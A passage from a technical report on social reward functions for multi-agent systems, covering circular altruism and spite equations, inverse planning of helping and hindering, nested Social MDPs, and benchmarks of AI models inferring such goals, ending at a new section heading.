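Suppose the environment gives two agents 1 point each, and each agent puts a weight of 1 on the other's full social reward. Then $u_1 = 1 + u_2$ and $u_2 = 1 + u_1$. Each reward would have to be 1 larger than the other, so there is no solution. If the agents instead put the same weights on each other's environment rewards, the game would be fully cooperative.

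Larger weights produce a solution, but an absurd one. If $u_i = r_i + 2u_j$ for both agents, the algebra gives

$$u_i = -\frac{r_i + 2r_j}{3}$$

Both agents now lose from the things each is supposed to enjoy. Ray and Vohra's *Games of Love and Hate* (2020) quotes the economist David Pearce's explanation from 1983. If agent 1 loses a point, agent 2 loses 2, agent 1 then loses another 4, and the losses keep growing. Solving the equations nevertheless gives this endless series a finite total with the wrong sign. A program that solved them without checking the weights would give no warning, and its two supposed altruists would try to reduce both environment rewards. Ray and Vohra also credit the example to Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), which has a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other.

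Nonlinear formulas can also have several solutions. If each agent's social reward is the square root of the other's, both rewards can be 0 or both can be 1. The same actions then fit either solution, so an agent choosing between actions can't tell how much reward each would bring.

To rule out these failures with more agents, we can put all the weights in a matrix $W$ with zeros on its diagonal. The equations become $u = r + Wu$, and their solution is $u = (I-W)^{-1}r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Pearce's condition, for agents with positive weights, is that every principal minor of $I - W$ is positive. A principal minor is the determinant left after deleting some of the agents' rows and columns, so every subgroup must pass the test as well as the whole group. For two agents, the test is $w_{12}w_{21} < 1$.

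Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies the problem through dominant-diagonal matrices, and extends the theory to endless chains of generations. The matrix $I - W$ has a dominant diagonal if there is a positive number $h_i$ for each agent such that

$$h_i > \sum_{j\ne i} h_j\,|w_{ij}|$$

The numbers $h_i$ amount to a change of units. In the new units, the sizes of each agent's weights on the others must add up to less than 1. An agent can therefore have a weight of 3 on another agent, provided that the other's weight on it is below 1/3. (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, say that with two agents both weights must be below 1, but this is true only if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal.)

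Small weights can still fail in a large group. Suppose eleven agents each put a weight of 0.1 on each of the other ten. Any two of them alone would be far inside the limit, since the product of their weights is only 0.01. But summing the eleven equations gives a total social reward equal to itself plus the total environment reward, which is impossible unless the environment rewards sum to zero. In a group of $n$ agents with equal positive weights, each weight has to be below $1/(n-1)$.

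Agents that find their social rewards by repeated updating need a stricter condition if some weights are negative. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 2 on agent 2, and agent 2 has a weight of −1 on agent 1. Agent 1 has a sensible solution, $u_1 = (r_1 + 2r_2)/3$. But if each agent keeps recalculating its reward from the other's latest one, an initial error doubles and changes sign on every round trip. Heifetz and colleagues show that the updates converge only if the product of the weights lies between −1 and 1.

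### Three agents

With a third agent, the circularity can change behaviour. Suppose first that agents 2 and 3 may care about each other but are indifferent to agent 1. The two-agent solution gives their social rewards:

$$u_2 = \frac{r_2 + w_{23}r_3}{1-w_{23}w_{32}}, \qquad u_3 = \frac{r_3 + w_{32}r_2}{1-w_{23}w_{32}}$$

Substituting these into $u_1 = r_1 + w_{12}u_2 + w_{13}u_3$ and collecting the terms in $r_2$ gives agent 1's effective weight on agent 2's environment reward:

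$$\frac{w_{12} + w_{13}w_{32}}{1 - w_{23}w_{32}}$$

The first term in the numerator is agent 1's direct concern for agent 2. The second is its concern for agent 3 multiplied by agent 3's concern for agent 2. The denominator accounts for the echoes between agents 2 and 3. If those two also care about agent 1, further echoes pass through agent 1. As long as Pearce's condition on the principal minors holds, these multiply all of agent 1's terms by the same positive number, so the effective weight stays the same.

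In the table, agent 1 has no direct concern for agent 2 and a weight of 0.6 on agent 3.

| Agent 3's weight on agent 2 | Agent 2's weight on agent 3 | Agent 1's effective weight on agent 2 | Agent 1's effective weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.56 | 0.94 |

In the second row, agent 1 cares about agent 2, its friend's friend. Its effective weight on agent 2 is 0.36, which is above 1/4, so in a prisoner's dilemma it would cooperate if it expected agent 2 to defect. When agents 2 and 3 care about each other, agent 1's weight on agent 3 also rises, from 0.6 to 0.94. This is above 2/3, so agent 1 cooperates with agent 3 whatever agent 3 does, although agent 1's own formula hasn't changed.

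Mutual spite between agents 2 and 3 raises agent 1's weight on agent 3 by just as much. A gain for agent 3 makes agent 2 worse off, which makes agent 3 even better off. Similarly, two negative weights in a chain make a positive one, so an agent that dislikes agent 3 will tend to help any agent that agent 3 dislikes.

An agent can even hinder someone it likes. If agent 1 has a direct weight of 0.3 on agent 2 and 0.6 on agent 3, and agent 3 has a weight of −0.6 on agent 2, then agent 1's effective weight on agent 2 is $0.3 + 0.6 \times (-0.6) = -0.06$. The sign of an agent's direct weight is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour unless we also know the other agents' weights.

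It may seem odd to attribute such calculations to the agent. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which one person cares about a second, who has a close friend the first may never have heard of. The equations imply that the first person values the friend's gains anyway. Heifetz and colleagues prefer to assume that each individual takes other people's welfare as given, without tracing where it came from. This is more realistic for people, but a planning agent that has everyone's formulas could do the full calculation.

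A designer can avoid the circularity by weighting only environment rewards, as *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) does, or by cutting the nesting off at a fixed level. If the weights are linear and fixed, putting the effective weights directly on environment rewards gives the same behaviour as the circular definition. But if agents 2 and 3 later start to care about each other, the circular definition changes how agent 1 treats them both, whereas with weights on environment rewards the designer would have to revise agent 1's formula by hand.

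*The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2025) lets agents choose their own weights. Agents adjust the weights to make themselves happier, but caring about others reduces the happiness they get from their own payoffs. An agent therefore gains by caring about someone who is happy enough to make up for that loss. Rich agents tend to stay selfish, and spite appears only if someone's baseline happiness is negative. These results follow from the assumption about how agents choose, not from data on people. A constant bonus to agent 2's reward doesn't change agent 1's behaviour when weights are fixed, but it can make agent 1 care more about agent 2 when agents choose their weights.

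### Love, hate and efficiency

Ray and Vohra prove that in one class of games, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether agents feel affection or hatred for each other. This means that no other combination of actions would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In these games, an agent's full social reward depends on its own action and on the other agents' full social rewards, but not directly on their actions. Each agent's reward must vary continuously with the others' rewards. The equations must also be coherent, meaning that every combination of actions gives exactly one set of social rewards and that very large rewards don't reinforce themselves. The same must hold for every subgroup when the other agents' rewards are fixed.

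In the linear case the proof is short. Agent 1's action affects only $r_1$, which has a positive multiplier in agent 1's social reward, so agent 1 does best by maximising $r_1$, just as a selfish agent would. Agent 2 likewise maximises $r_2$. Suppose some other pair of actions made at least one agent better off and neither worse off. Both environment rewards were already at their maximum, so neither can have risen. Agent 1's social reward can therefore have risen by at most $w_{12}$ times the rise in agent 2's, and agent 2's by at most $w_{21}$ times the rise in agent 1's. If either weight is zero or negative, neither social reward can have risen. If both are positive, agent 1's gain is at most $w_{12}w_{21}$ times itself, so if that product is below 1, the gain must be zero, and the same argument applies to agent 2. No such pair of actions exists, because caring can only pass on a gain that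 starts with a rise in one of the environment rewards.

Ray and Vohra need a different argument because their formulas can take almost any continuous shape. They first show that an agent gains by changing its action exactly when it would gain if all the other agents' social rewards stayed fixed. They then assume, for contradiction, that some other pair of actions is better for two agents than an equilibrium. With those better actions fixed, one curve shows agent 1's social reward for each level of agent 2's, and another shows the reverse. The curves cross at the better outcome. But because neither agent gains by leaving the equilibrium, and because large rewards don't amplify themselves, the curves must cross a second time. The same actions would then have two sets of social rewards, which contradicts coherence.

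For larger groups, the proof removes agents a few at a time while fixing their rewards, so every subgroup has to be coherent too. Without that requirement, Ray and Vohra construct a three-agent game with an equilibrium that gives the agents about 0.95, 0.5 and 0.26, although other actions would give all three 1. Heifetz and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for smooth formulas that allows stronger feelings. In the linear two-agent case, their version requires only that the product of the weights be below 1, whereas Ray and Vohra's requires each weight to be between −1 and 1.

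Ray and Vohra illustrate what goes wrong beyond these limits with Bergstrom's story of two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy. Each enjoys whiskey, can drink at most one unit of it, and puts a weight of −2 on the other's social reward. Solving for their social rewards gives $u_i = (-r_i + 2r_j)/3$, so each prefers to drink nothing and both get a social reward of 0. If both drank their whiskey, each would get 1/3.

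An outcome can be efficient here even if the agents enjoy it very little. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, two agents each earn an environment reward of 1.5 at their best action. Their social rewards are 3 each if they put weights of 1/2 on each other and 1 each if the weights are −1/2, but they act the same way in both cases. In the linear version of these games, altruism and spite change how much the agents enjoy the outcome but not the outcome itself.

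Actions can change if the formula isn't a simple sum. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, one agent's spite grows with its own level of activity. At equilibrium, that agent chooses a level of about 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that would maximise its own part of the reward, but the equilibrium is still efficient.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's action directly changes what the other earns. If a selfish player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 0 because of the defection, not because the other's 5 points distress them. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium that leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation, so the theorem can't apply.

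Ray and Vohra show that one can nevertheless write such games as if the players cared only about each other's rewards. With the payoffs used here, a defector receives $5 - 4u_j$ and a cooperator receives $7.5 - 1.5u_j$. Two defectors then get 1 each and two cooperators get 3 each. When only one defects, the defector gets $5 - 4\times 0 = 5$ and the cooperator gets $7.5 - 1.5\times 5 = 0$. These are the right payoffs, but the formulas describe two selfish players as if they hated each other. The product of their weights is 2.25 when both cooperate, 6 when one defects and 16 when both defect, all above the limit of 1. The theorem implies that any other way of writing the game will also lack either coherence or continuity. The same is true of coordination games such as the Stag Hunt, in which both players can get stuck gathering mushrooms instead of hunting the stag.

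The theorem doesn't cover most environments in which researchers train social agents, because one agent's actions can affect another's environment reward. For example, an agent can eat the apples another was heading for, or block its path. In the linear games where the theorem guarantees an efficient outcome, each agent's environment reward depends only on its own actions, and a designer would gain nothing by adding social rewards.

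The guarantee can fail when people share a fixed resource. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who divide one unit of a good, with each person's own reward equal to the logarithm of their share. Suppose the first has 80 per cent and each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's full social reward. Both would be happier if the first person's share fell to two-thirds, but in this example neither can give anything away. Allowing gifts doesn't always solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow found in 1981 that voluntary giving among three or more people can be inefficient even if they all care about one another, because anyone who wants a poorer person to be better off also benefits when somebody else makes the gift.

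## How can an agent help or hinder another whose goal it must infer?

The equations in the previous section treat every agent's reward and every weight as known. In practice, an agent usually has to infer them from the others' actions. A robot helping someone water the garden must first guess which plant they are heading for, and its plans will go wrong if it mistakes an obstructive partner for an indifferent one. The standard way to make such guesses is inverse planning. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* builds inverse planning into the reward of an agent that takes part in the interaction.

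### Inverse planning

Inverse planning reverses ordinary planning, which computes the actions that serve a given goal. An observer uses it to infer an agent's goal from its actions. The observer lists the possible goals, computes how an agent with each of them would probably act, and uses Bayes' rule to favour the goals that best predicted what the agent did.

The calculation has to allow for mistakes. If the observer assumed that agents always choose the best action, a single odd step would rule out the agent's true goal for good. Most models therefore use a softmax policy, in which better actions are more likely but none is impossible:

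$$P(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\; e^{\beta\,Q(s,a,g)}$$

Here $Q(s,a,g)$ is the return that an agent with goal $g$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plans sensibly from then on. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. After watching a series of actions, the observer's belief is

$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,g)$$

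Suppose an agent can step towards either a flower or a tree, and a step towards the one it wants is worth one point more to it than a step towards the other. With $\beta = 2$, it steps towards the one it wants $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as towards the other. An observer who at first thinks both goals equally likely will be 88 per cent sure that the agent wants the flower after seeing it take one step towards the flower, and 98 per cent sure after two.

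*Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) extended this method from goals about places to goals about other agents. It covered only two such goals, approaching another agent and avoiding it. The reward for approaching falls as the distance between the agents grows, and the reward for avoiding rises. Twenty people watched short animations of a red and a green dot on a grid divided by walls, and judged what each dot was trying to do. Some animations showed the same movements but had the gaps in the walls in different places.

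The gaps changed people's judgements. When the red dot moved towards the green one and had an exit behind it, people were confident that it was approaching, presumably because a dot trying to escape would have used the exit. Without the exit, they were unsure. Inverse planning predicted this shift, but a simpler model based only on whether the dots were getting closer made the same prediction in both cases.

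Baker and colleagues also tried two versions of the planner. In the first, each dot expects the other to wander at random. In the second, each dot uses the other's goal to predict its moves. The two versions made such similar predictions that the experiment couldn't show which one people use. They left helping and hindering for later work, but suggested that agents who help or hinder have a reward built from another agent's reward.

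### A helper and a hinderer in a maze

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, took up that suggestion a year later. If agent $j$ has a social goal towards agent $i$, its reward is

$$R_j(s,a_j)=w\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(s,a_i)\big]-c(s,a_j)$$

The first term is the reward that agent $j$ expects agent $i$ to get, multiplied by the social weight, and the second is the cost of agent $j$'s own action. Unlike the basic formula, this one has no task reward for agent $j$, because an agent in this model has either a social goal or a goal of its own, never both. The weight therefore sets how much agent $i$'s reward counts relative to agent $j$'s effort. Moving costs 1 and staying put costs 0.1, and Ullman and colleagues considered weights between 1 and 9 for a helper. Since $R_i$ includes agent $i$'s action costs, a helper also gains by saving agent $i$ effort.

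Under the formula, any action counts as helping if it raises the other agent's expected reward. This can include pushing the agent towards a goal, clearing an obstacle from its path or stepping aside, and the helper chooses among them by planning.

To test the model, Ullman and colleagues made 24 animations of a Large and a Small agent in a maze containing a flower and a tree. Half the mazes also had a boulder. The Large agent could push the boulder and the Small agent, whose moves failed about 40 per cent of the time. Twenty adults saw each animation cut off at three points and then in full, which gave 96 clips. After each clip, they chose one of four goals for the Large agent: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping or hindering.

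The task was hard because some animations were cut off while several explanations were still possible. In one, the Large agent walks across both plants, so it might want either of them or be waiting for the Small agent. It then moves down and blocks the Small agent's path. At that point, people's judgments and the inverse-planning model's output both strongly favoured hindering. Eight frames later, a rival model based on ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance, still did not clearly favour either helping or hindering.

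The table shows how closely each model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements.

| Goal of the Large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Visual cues work slightly better for the plants, where noticing what the agent is approaching is enough. They do worse for the social goals because helping and hindering can look alike up close. The cue model did worse there even though Ullman and colleagues had fitted it to the participants' judgements. When they fitted it only to mazes without a boulder and tested it on mazes with one, its correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.42. They also tuned the inverse-planning model to some extent, by averaging it over a range of reward settings that suited the animations. For the full animations, its top-ranked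 goal matched people's in 23 of the 24 cases.

People and the model disagreed at some earlier points. In one animation, the Small agent is almost at the flower when the Large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step closer and leaves for the tree. People saw this as help. In the model, a helper would have saved itself the effort, because the Small agent was about to arrive anyway. A helper in the model also has no reason to help someone whose goal is out of reach, although people often help in such cases. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a helper's reward might include the other agent's prospects (its value function) as well as the rewards that agent actually receives.

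### Social MDPs

In the maze, the Large agent plans as if it already knew what the Small agent wants, and only the onlooker has to guess. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* gives the guessing to the agents themselves. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov game with a single agent, and a Social MDP adds to it the agent's estimates of what the others want. Each agent now has a physical goal, such as watering the tree, as well as a weight on the other agent's reward, so it can help without abandoning its own task. At level $l$, agent $i$'s reward is

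$$R_i^{\,l}=r_i+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,\tilde R_j^{\,l-1}-c(a_i)$$

The tilde marks an estimate. An agent at level $l$ assumes the others reason one level lower. The nesting stops at level 0 because the reward below that level is zero. At level 0, an agent has only its own task and its action costs. At level 1, it can help or hinder another agent, but it assumes the other has only a physical goal. At level 2, it assumes the other may also be trying to help or hinder. The definition allows any function of the other's estimated reward in place of the weight, but the experiments use only a weight.

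The agent starts with uniform beliefs about the other's physical goal, $g_j$, and about the other's weight on its own reward, $w_{ji}$. After each step, it updates its belief about the weight by asking how likely the other's latest action was under each possible value:

$$P_{t}(w_{ji})\;\propto\;P_{t-1}(w_{ji})\sum_{g_j}P(a_j\mid s,w_{ji},g_j)$$

(The original formula also has a factor for the physics of the environment, but it is the same for every weight and cancels out.) For its belief about the physical goal, the agent instead calculates how well each goal explains everything that has happened so far, averaged over the possible weights.

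Keeping these two beliefs separate loses information about how they depend on each other. If a red robot carries a can to the tree, its own goal may be to water the tree, or it may want the flower watered but be helping a yellow robot that wants the tree watered. Two separate beliefs can't represent the fact that the red robot must be helping if its own goal is the flower, but a joint belief could. The formula above also gives every physical goal equal weight in the sum, even one that the agent has nearly ruled out.

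The probabilities $P(a_j\mid s,w_{ji},g_j)$ come from a softmax policy like the one above. To compute them, the agent solves the other's planning problem at one level below its own. For a level-2 agent, this level-1 problem contains a level-0 problem for the agent itself. The agent then averages over its beliefs about the other's goal, weight and next action, and deterministically takes the action with the highest expected return.

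When a helper is unsure of the other agent's goal, the weight $w$ it places on the other's reward determines how sure it must be before it helps. Suppose the helper loses a point by carrying the can to the flower. The other agent gains a point if it wanted the flower, but loses a point if it wanted the tree and has to bring the can back. If the helper believes with probability $p$ that the goal is the flower, carrying the can is worthwhile when $w(2p-1) > 1$. A helper with $w = 2$ must be more than 75 per cent sure, so in the earlier example it would act after seeing one step towards the flower. With $w = 1.25$, it must be more than 90 per cent sure and would wait for a second step. With a weight of 1 or less, it never helps in this case, however sure it is. An agent that seems indifferent may therefore just be unsure what the other wants.

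The computation needed for nested planning grows quickly with the number of agents. Every agent has to model each of the others, who do the same, so with $A$ agents the models form a tree that branches $A-1$ ways at every level. Two agents need one model at each level, while five need 4 at the first step down and 16 at the second. The planner must also repeat this work for every combination of goal and weight it considers possible. The experiments use two agents and stop at level 2. Possible shortcuts include ignoring agents that are far away and training a neural network to make the first guess.

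Both agents can see everything in the environment except each other's goals. Neither can mislead the other about where the can is, because a Social MDP nests estimates of rewards but not beliefs about the world. Interactive POMDPs, an older family of models, do nest such beliefs. The two could in principle be combined, but the calculation would soon become intractable.

### What the second level adds

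In the example from the first section, a red robot either helps a yellow robot by carrying a watering can towards a tree or keeps blocking the yellow robot. The grid also holds a second can, which the yellow robot can move only with great effort. At level 1, the yellow robot assumes that the red one has its own task. When the red robot helps, the yellow one follows it around without realising that it is being helped. When the red robot hinders, the yellow one keeps trying for the easier can and never gets it.

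At level 2, the yellow robot recognises the help, predicts where the red robot is taking the can and goes to meet it. Against a hinderer, it gives up on the easier can and moves the heavier one. In the helping scenario, the yellow robot has a weight of 0 on the red robot's reward, so the extra level doesn't change its goal, and all the improvement comes from better predictions.

If the weight isn't 0, the second level also changes the agent's own reward. Leaving out action costs, agent 2's reward at level 1 is $r_2 + w_{21}r_1$. Putting this into agent 1's reward at level 2 gives

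$$R_1^{\,2}=r_1+w_{12}(r_2+w_{21}r_1)=(1+w_{12}w_{21})\,r_1+w_{12}\,r_2$$

This follows from the definition, but the experiment did not report it. The table extends it by one level, for agents that have correctly inferred each other's weights, and compares the result with the full circular solution from the previous section.

| Level | Agent 1's reward | Helper facing a hinderer (w₁₂ = 2, w₂₁ = −1) | Two altruists (both weights 1/2) |
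|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r₁ | r₁ | r₁ |
| 1 | r₁ + w₁₂r₂ | r₁ + 2r₂ | r₁ + 0.5r₂ |
| 2 | (1 + w₁₂w₂₁)r₁ + w₁₂r₂ | −r₁ + 2r₂ | 1.25r₁ + 0.5r₂ |
| 3 | (1 + w₁₂w₂₁)(r₁ + w₁₂r₂) | −r₁ − 2r₂ | 1.25r₁ + 0.63r₂ |
| No cut-off | (r₁ + w₁₂r₂)/(1 − w₁₂w₂₁) | (r₁ + 2r₂)/3 | 1.33r₁ + 0.67r₂ |

At level 2, a helper with a weight of 2 that faces a hinderer with a weight of −1 wants its own task to fail. The hinderer is rewarded for that failure, and the helper values the hinderer's reward twice as much as its own task. Action costs nest in the same way, so the helper would even value its own wasted effort. If it starts with uniform beliefs over weights from −2 to 2, its average estimate of the other's weight is 0, and the multiplier on its own reward is 1. The multiplier falls as the helper becomes convinced that the other is hostile, and turns negative once the average estimate drops below −1/2.

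This could be read as extreme self-sacrifice, but at level 3 the same supposed helper wants both agents to fail, which is harder to defend. Cutting off the nesting causes these reversals. Each extra level is one round of the repeated updating described in the previous section, which settles down only if the product of the two weights lies between −1 and 1. Here the product is −2, so the rewards swing back and forth and get larger. Without a cut-off, the helper would still value both its own reward and the other's. At level 2, six of the experiment's 49 pairs of weights make the multiplier on agent 1's own reward negative, and another six make it zero.

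Smaller weights avoid the reversals, but the second level can still change behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, two level-1 agents with weights of 0.8 on each other both cooperate, because 0.8 is above both thresholds, 1/4 and 2/3. At level 2, each agent's reward is $1.64r_i + 0.8r_j$, an effective weight of only 0.49. Each still expects the other to cooperate, because it assumes the other is at level 1. But 0.49 is below 2/3, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator, so both defect and each earns 1 instead of 3.

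An agent that counts the other's concern once, but not the repeated effects that follow, overvalues its own reward. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* describes agents at deeper levels as behaving more optimally and more socially, which is true of the yellow robot but not in general.

### How well do Social MDPs match human judgements?

The experiment gave each robot one of seven weights (−2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 or 2) and gave the pair either the same physical goal or different ones, for a total of 98 scenarios. Each scenario ran twice, once with the robots reasoning at level 1 and once at level 2. Twelve people watched the 196 videos and estimated at various points how much a robot cared about its own goal and how much it was helping or hindering the other. The Social MDP, the inverse-planning model of Ullman and colleagues, and a newer cue-based model estimated the same quantities.

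Over all 98 scenarios, the Social MDP's estimates of social goals correlated with people's at 0.83, compared with 0.76 for inverse planning and 0.19 for the cue-based model. For physical goals, the correlations were 0.74, 0.64 and 0.06. The text of the final version of *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* also gives 0.89, 0.81 and 0.23 for social goals, but these figures appear to be left over from the submission copy, where they describe only ten videos of five scenarios. The models rank in the same order in both sets, but the figures for all 98 scenarios are more reliable.

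In a closer look at five scenarios, all three models did about equally well on level-1 robots. Their results differed on level-2 robots, where the two older models mostly detected a weak social goal or none.

The comparison favours the Social MDP in two ways. The robots in the videos chose their actions with a Social MDP, so as an observer it was inverting its own planning method. Ullman's model also assumes that an agent has either a physical goal or a social one, whereas most robots in these videos had both. Given these disadvantages, 0.76 is a respectable score for Ullman's model. The test does show that people can recognise the planner's behaviour as helping or hindering, although it used only twelve raters and a single simple grid. Later extensions of the Social MDP cover competition and exchange.

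### Can AI models recognise helping and hindering?

General-purpose AI models don't have an explicit planner to invert. Researchers have used household scenes and animations to test whether these models can still recognise helping and hindering.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 simulated interactions between two people at home, each presented partly in video and partly in text. In one, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet that doesn't contain one. She may be hindering him, or she may have made a mistake while trying to help. The person or model answering is therefore told that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, and must decide whether she is helping, hindering or indifferent. Such ambiguity can't arise in a Social MDP, because everyone can see where everything is.

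People answered 94.4 per cent of the questions about social goals correctly, while GPT-4o scored 39.6 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.9 per cent. Guessing among the three options would score about 33 per cent. The models did worst when someone was hindering, and often couldn't distinguish deliberate obstruction from a failed attempt to help. Failure to recognise the actions in the video wasn't the main problem, since GPT-4o's score across all question types rose only from 50.6 to 53.2 per cent when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of those actions.

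GPT-4o did much better as a component of an inverse planner. It estimates how likely each action and remark would be if the person were trying to help or to hinder, and Bayes' rule combines these estimates, so GPT-4o doesn't choose the answer itself. With Gemini 1.5 Pro processing the video, the system got 67.7 per cent of the social-goal questions right and 76.6 per cent overall. Shi and colleagues explain that it is easier for a language model to invent a lie for a hinderer to tell than to notice that someone is lying, and inverse planning only requires it to invent the lie.

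Newer models do better than these. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested several on a text-only version of the same benchmark, with the models answering directly. GPT-5.4 got 75.7 per cent of all questions right and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got 80.8 per cent. Size also mattered, as GPT-5.4-mini got only 46.3 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from removing the video, and the overall scores don't show whether hindering is still the hardest case.

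Qian and colleagues then made the models record what each person has seen, believes and wants at each step of the story, and choose the answer that fits this record. The record follows fixed rules. For example, a person's beliefs change only when they see or hear something new. With Claude Opus, this method averaged 95.9 per cent over five benchmarks, including MuMA-ToM. Simply asking a model to organise its reasoning this way wasn't enough, and lowered GPT-5.4's score on MuMA-ToM from 75.7 to 64.8 per cent. The gain seems to come from enforcing the rules, as inverse planning does through its built-in structure. But Qian and colleagues set up the method separately for each benchmark, and a robot in a real kitchen would not have that preparation.

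Text also removes the need to interpret movement. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people interpret movement in animations of two shapes that push objects around a walled space. In 100 test videos, people identified the shapes' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial with 89 per cent accuracy, and each shape's goal, out of 36 possibilities, with 78 per cent accuracy.

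Ying and colleagues' model, SIMPLE, combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. It estimates the shapes' goals, their strengths and the weight each places on the other, simulates what would follow, and revises the estimates where the simulation differs from the video. Its probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a neural network trained on these animations, and for an inverse planner without physics. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its result doesn't show what later models can do.

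The clearest failures came when two shapes pulled the same object in different directions. The trained network never identified the relationship correctly in these videos, and often classified the struggle as teamwork because the shapes and the object moved together. SIMPLE identified the relationship correctly 91 per cent of the time, but the goals only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people. It detected the conflict but sometimes inferred that one shape was trying to thwart the other when each just wanted the object for itself. In this report's terms, it inferred a negative weight where both weights were zero.

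## Can such rewards express competition, coercion and exchange?

A fixed social weight has only a sign and a size, so an agent with one can help or hinder more or less strongly, but it can't help only those who help it, or oppose another agent only when their goals clash. A more complicated function of the other agent's task reward would have the same limits, because it would still depend only on how well the other is doing, not on what the other intends.

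Tejwani and colleagues let the added term depend on the other agent's intentions, and in some cases on whether the two agents have the same physical goal. Their extended Social MDP defines five interactions: cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange. They attribute the list to microsociology, the study of small-scale, face-to-face behaviour. These definitions produce behaviour that a fixed weight can't, but they capture less than their names suggest. Competition is a switch between helping and hindering, coercion involves no threats, and exchange involves no promises.

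### Five interactions as reward terms

Agent 1's reward is its task reward $r_1$ plus a social term, minus the cost of its actions. The table gives the social term for each interaction, where $r_2$ is agent 1's estimate of agent 2's task reward and $R_2$ is its estimate of agent 2's full social reward, one level down. At level 1, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 has no social intentions, so the social term can't depend on them.

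| Agent 1's interaction | What agent 1 thinks agent 2 intends | Social term at level 2 and above | Social term at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Anything | R₂ | r₂ |
| Conflict | Anything | −R₂ | −r₂ |
| Competition | Cooperation or exchange | R₂ | −r₂ |
| Competition | Conflict or competition | −R₂ | −r₂ |
| Competition | Coercion | R₂ if their goals match, −R₂ if not | −r₂ |
| Coercion | Cooperation or exchange | r₁ + R₂ | r₁ |
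| Coercion | Conflict or coercion | r₁ − R₂ | r₁ |
| Coercion | Competition | R₂ if their goals match, r₁ − R₂ if not | r₁ |
| Exchange | Exchange | nr₂ + R₂, where n is small | None |
| Exchange | Anything else | Exchange is impossible | None |

Cooperation and conflict are the original Social MDP with weights of 1 and −1. Every competition term is also either R₂ or −R₂, so a level-2 competitor helps agents it thinks are friendly and hinders those it thinks are hostile. This is closer to reciprocity than to a race. No term rewards an agent for being first, although Tejwani and colleagues describe competitors as trying to accomplish goals first.

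Levine's formula from 1998 leads to much the same behaviour in a player whose own coefficient is 0. When $\lambda$ is positive, such a player puts a positive weight on altruists and a negative one on spiteful players. Levine's model is equivalent to a level-1 Social MDP only when $\lambda = 0$, although Tejwani and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. For other values of $\lambda$, Levine's players also have to judge how altruistic or spiteful the others are.

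At level 1, coercion adds a second copy of the agent's own task reward and includes no term for the other agent. A level-1 coercer is therefore a selfish agent that gives effort half as much weight relative to its task reward. In the experiments, a robot within five squares of its goal earns 0.25 more per step for each square closer it gets, and moving reduces its reward by 0.9 compared with standing still. The extra reward from a step towards the goal outweighs the penalty for moving after four time steps for an ordinary robot and after two for a coercer.

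The level-2 terms are harder to interpret because R₂ contains agent 1's reward. We can expand them by substituting agent 2's level-1 reward, as in the previous section. Leaving out action costs, that reward is $r_2 + r_1$ for a cooperator, $r_2 - r_1$ for an agent in conflict or competition, and $2r_2$ for a coercer. The next table shows what agent 1 maximises once it is sure of agent 2's intentions.

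| Agent 1's interaction | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 is in conflict or competition | Agent 2 coerces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2r₁ + r₂ | r₂ | r₁ + 2r₂ |
| Conflict | −r₂ | 2r₁ − r₂ | r₁ − 2r₂ |
| Competition | 2r₁ + r₂ | 2r₁ − r₂ | r₁ + 2r₂ if their goals match, r₁ − 2r₂ if not |
| Coercion | 3r₁ + r₂ | 3r₁ − r₂, or r₂ against a competitor with the same goal | 2r₁ − 2r₂ |

Some of these results are odd. Tejwani and colleagues describe competition as zero-sum, which requires a weight of −1, but two competitors at level 2 have an effective weight of only −1/2 on each other, while two coercers have a weight of −1. An agent that coerces a cooperator is mildly altruistic, with a weight of 1/3. If it coerces a competitor with the same goal, its own reward cancels out and it works entirely for the competitor. Like the reversals in the previous section, these results come from cutting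 off the nesting after two levels, and they would differ at level 3.

### Trading an axe for a log

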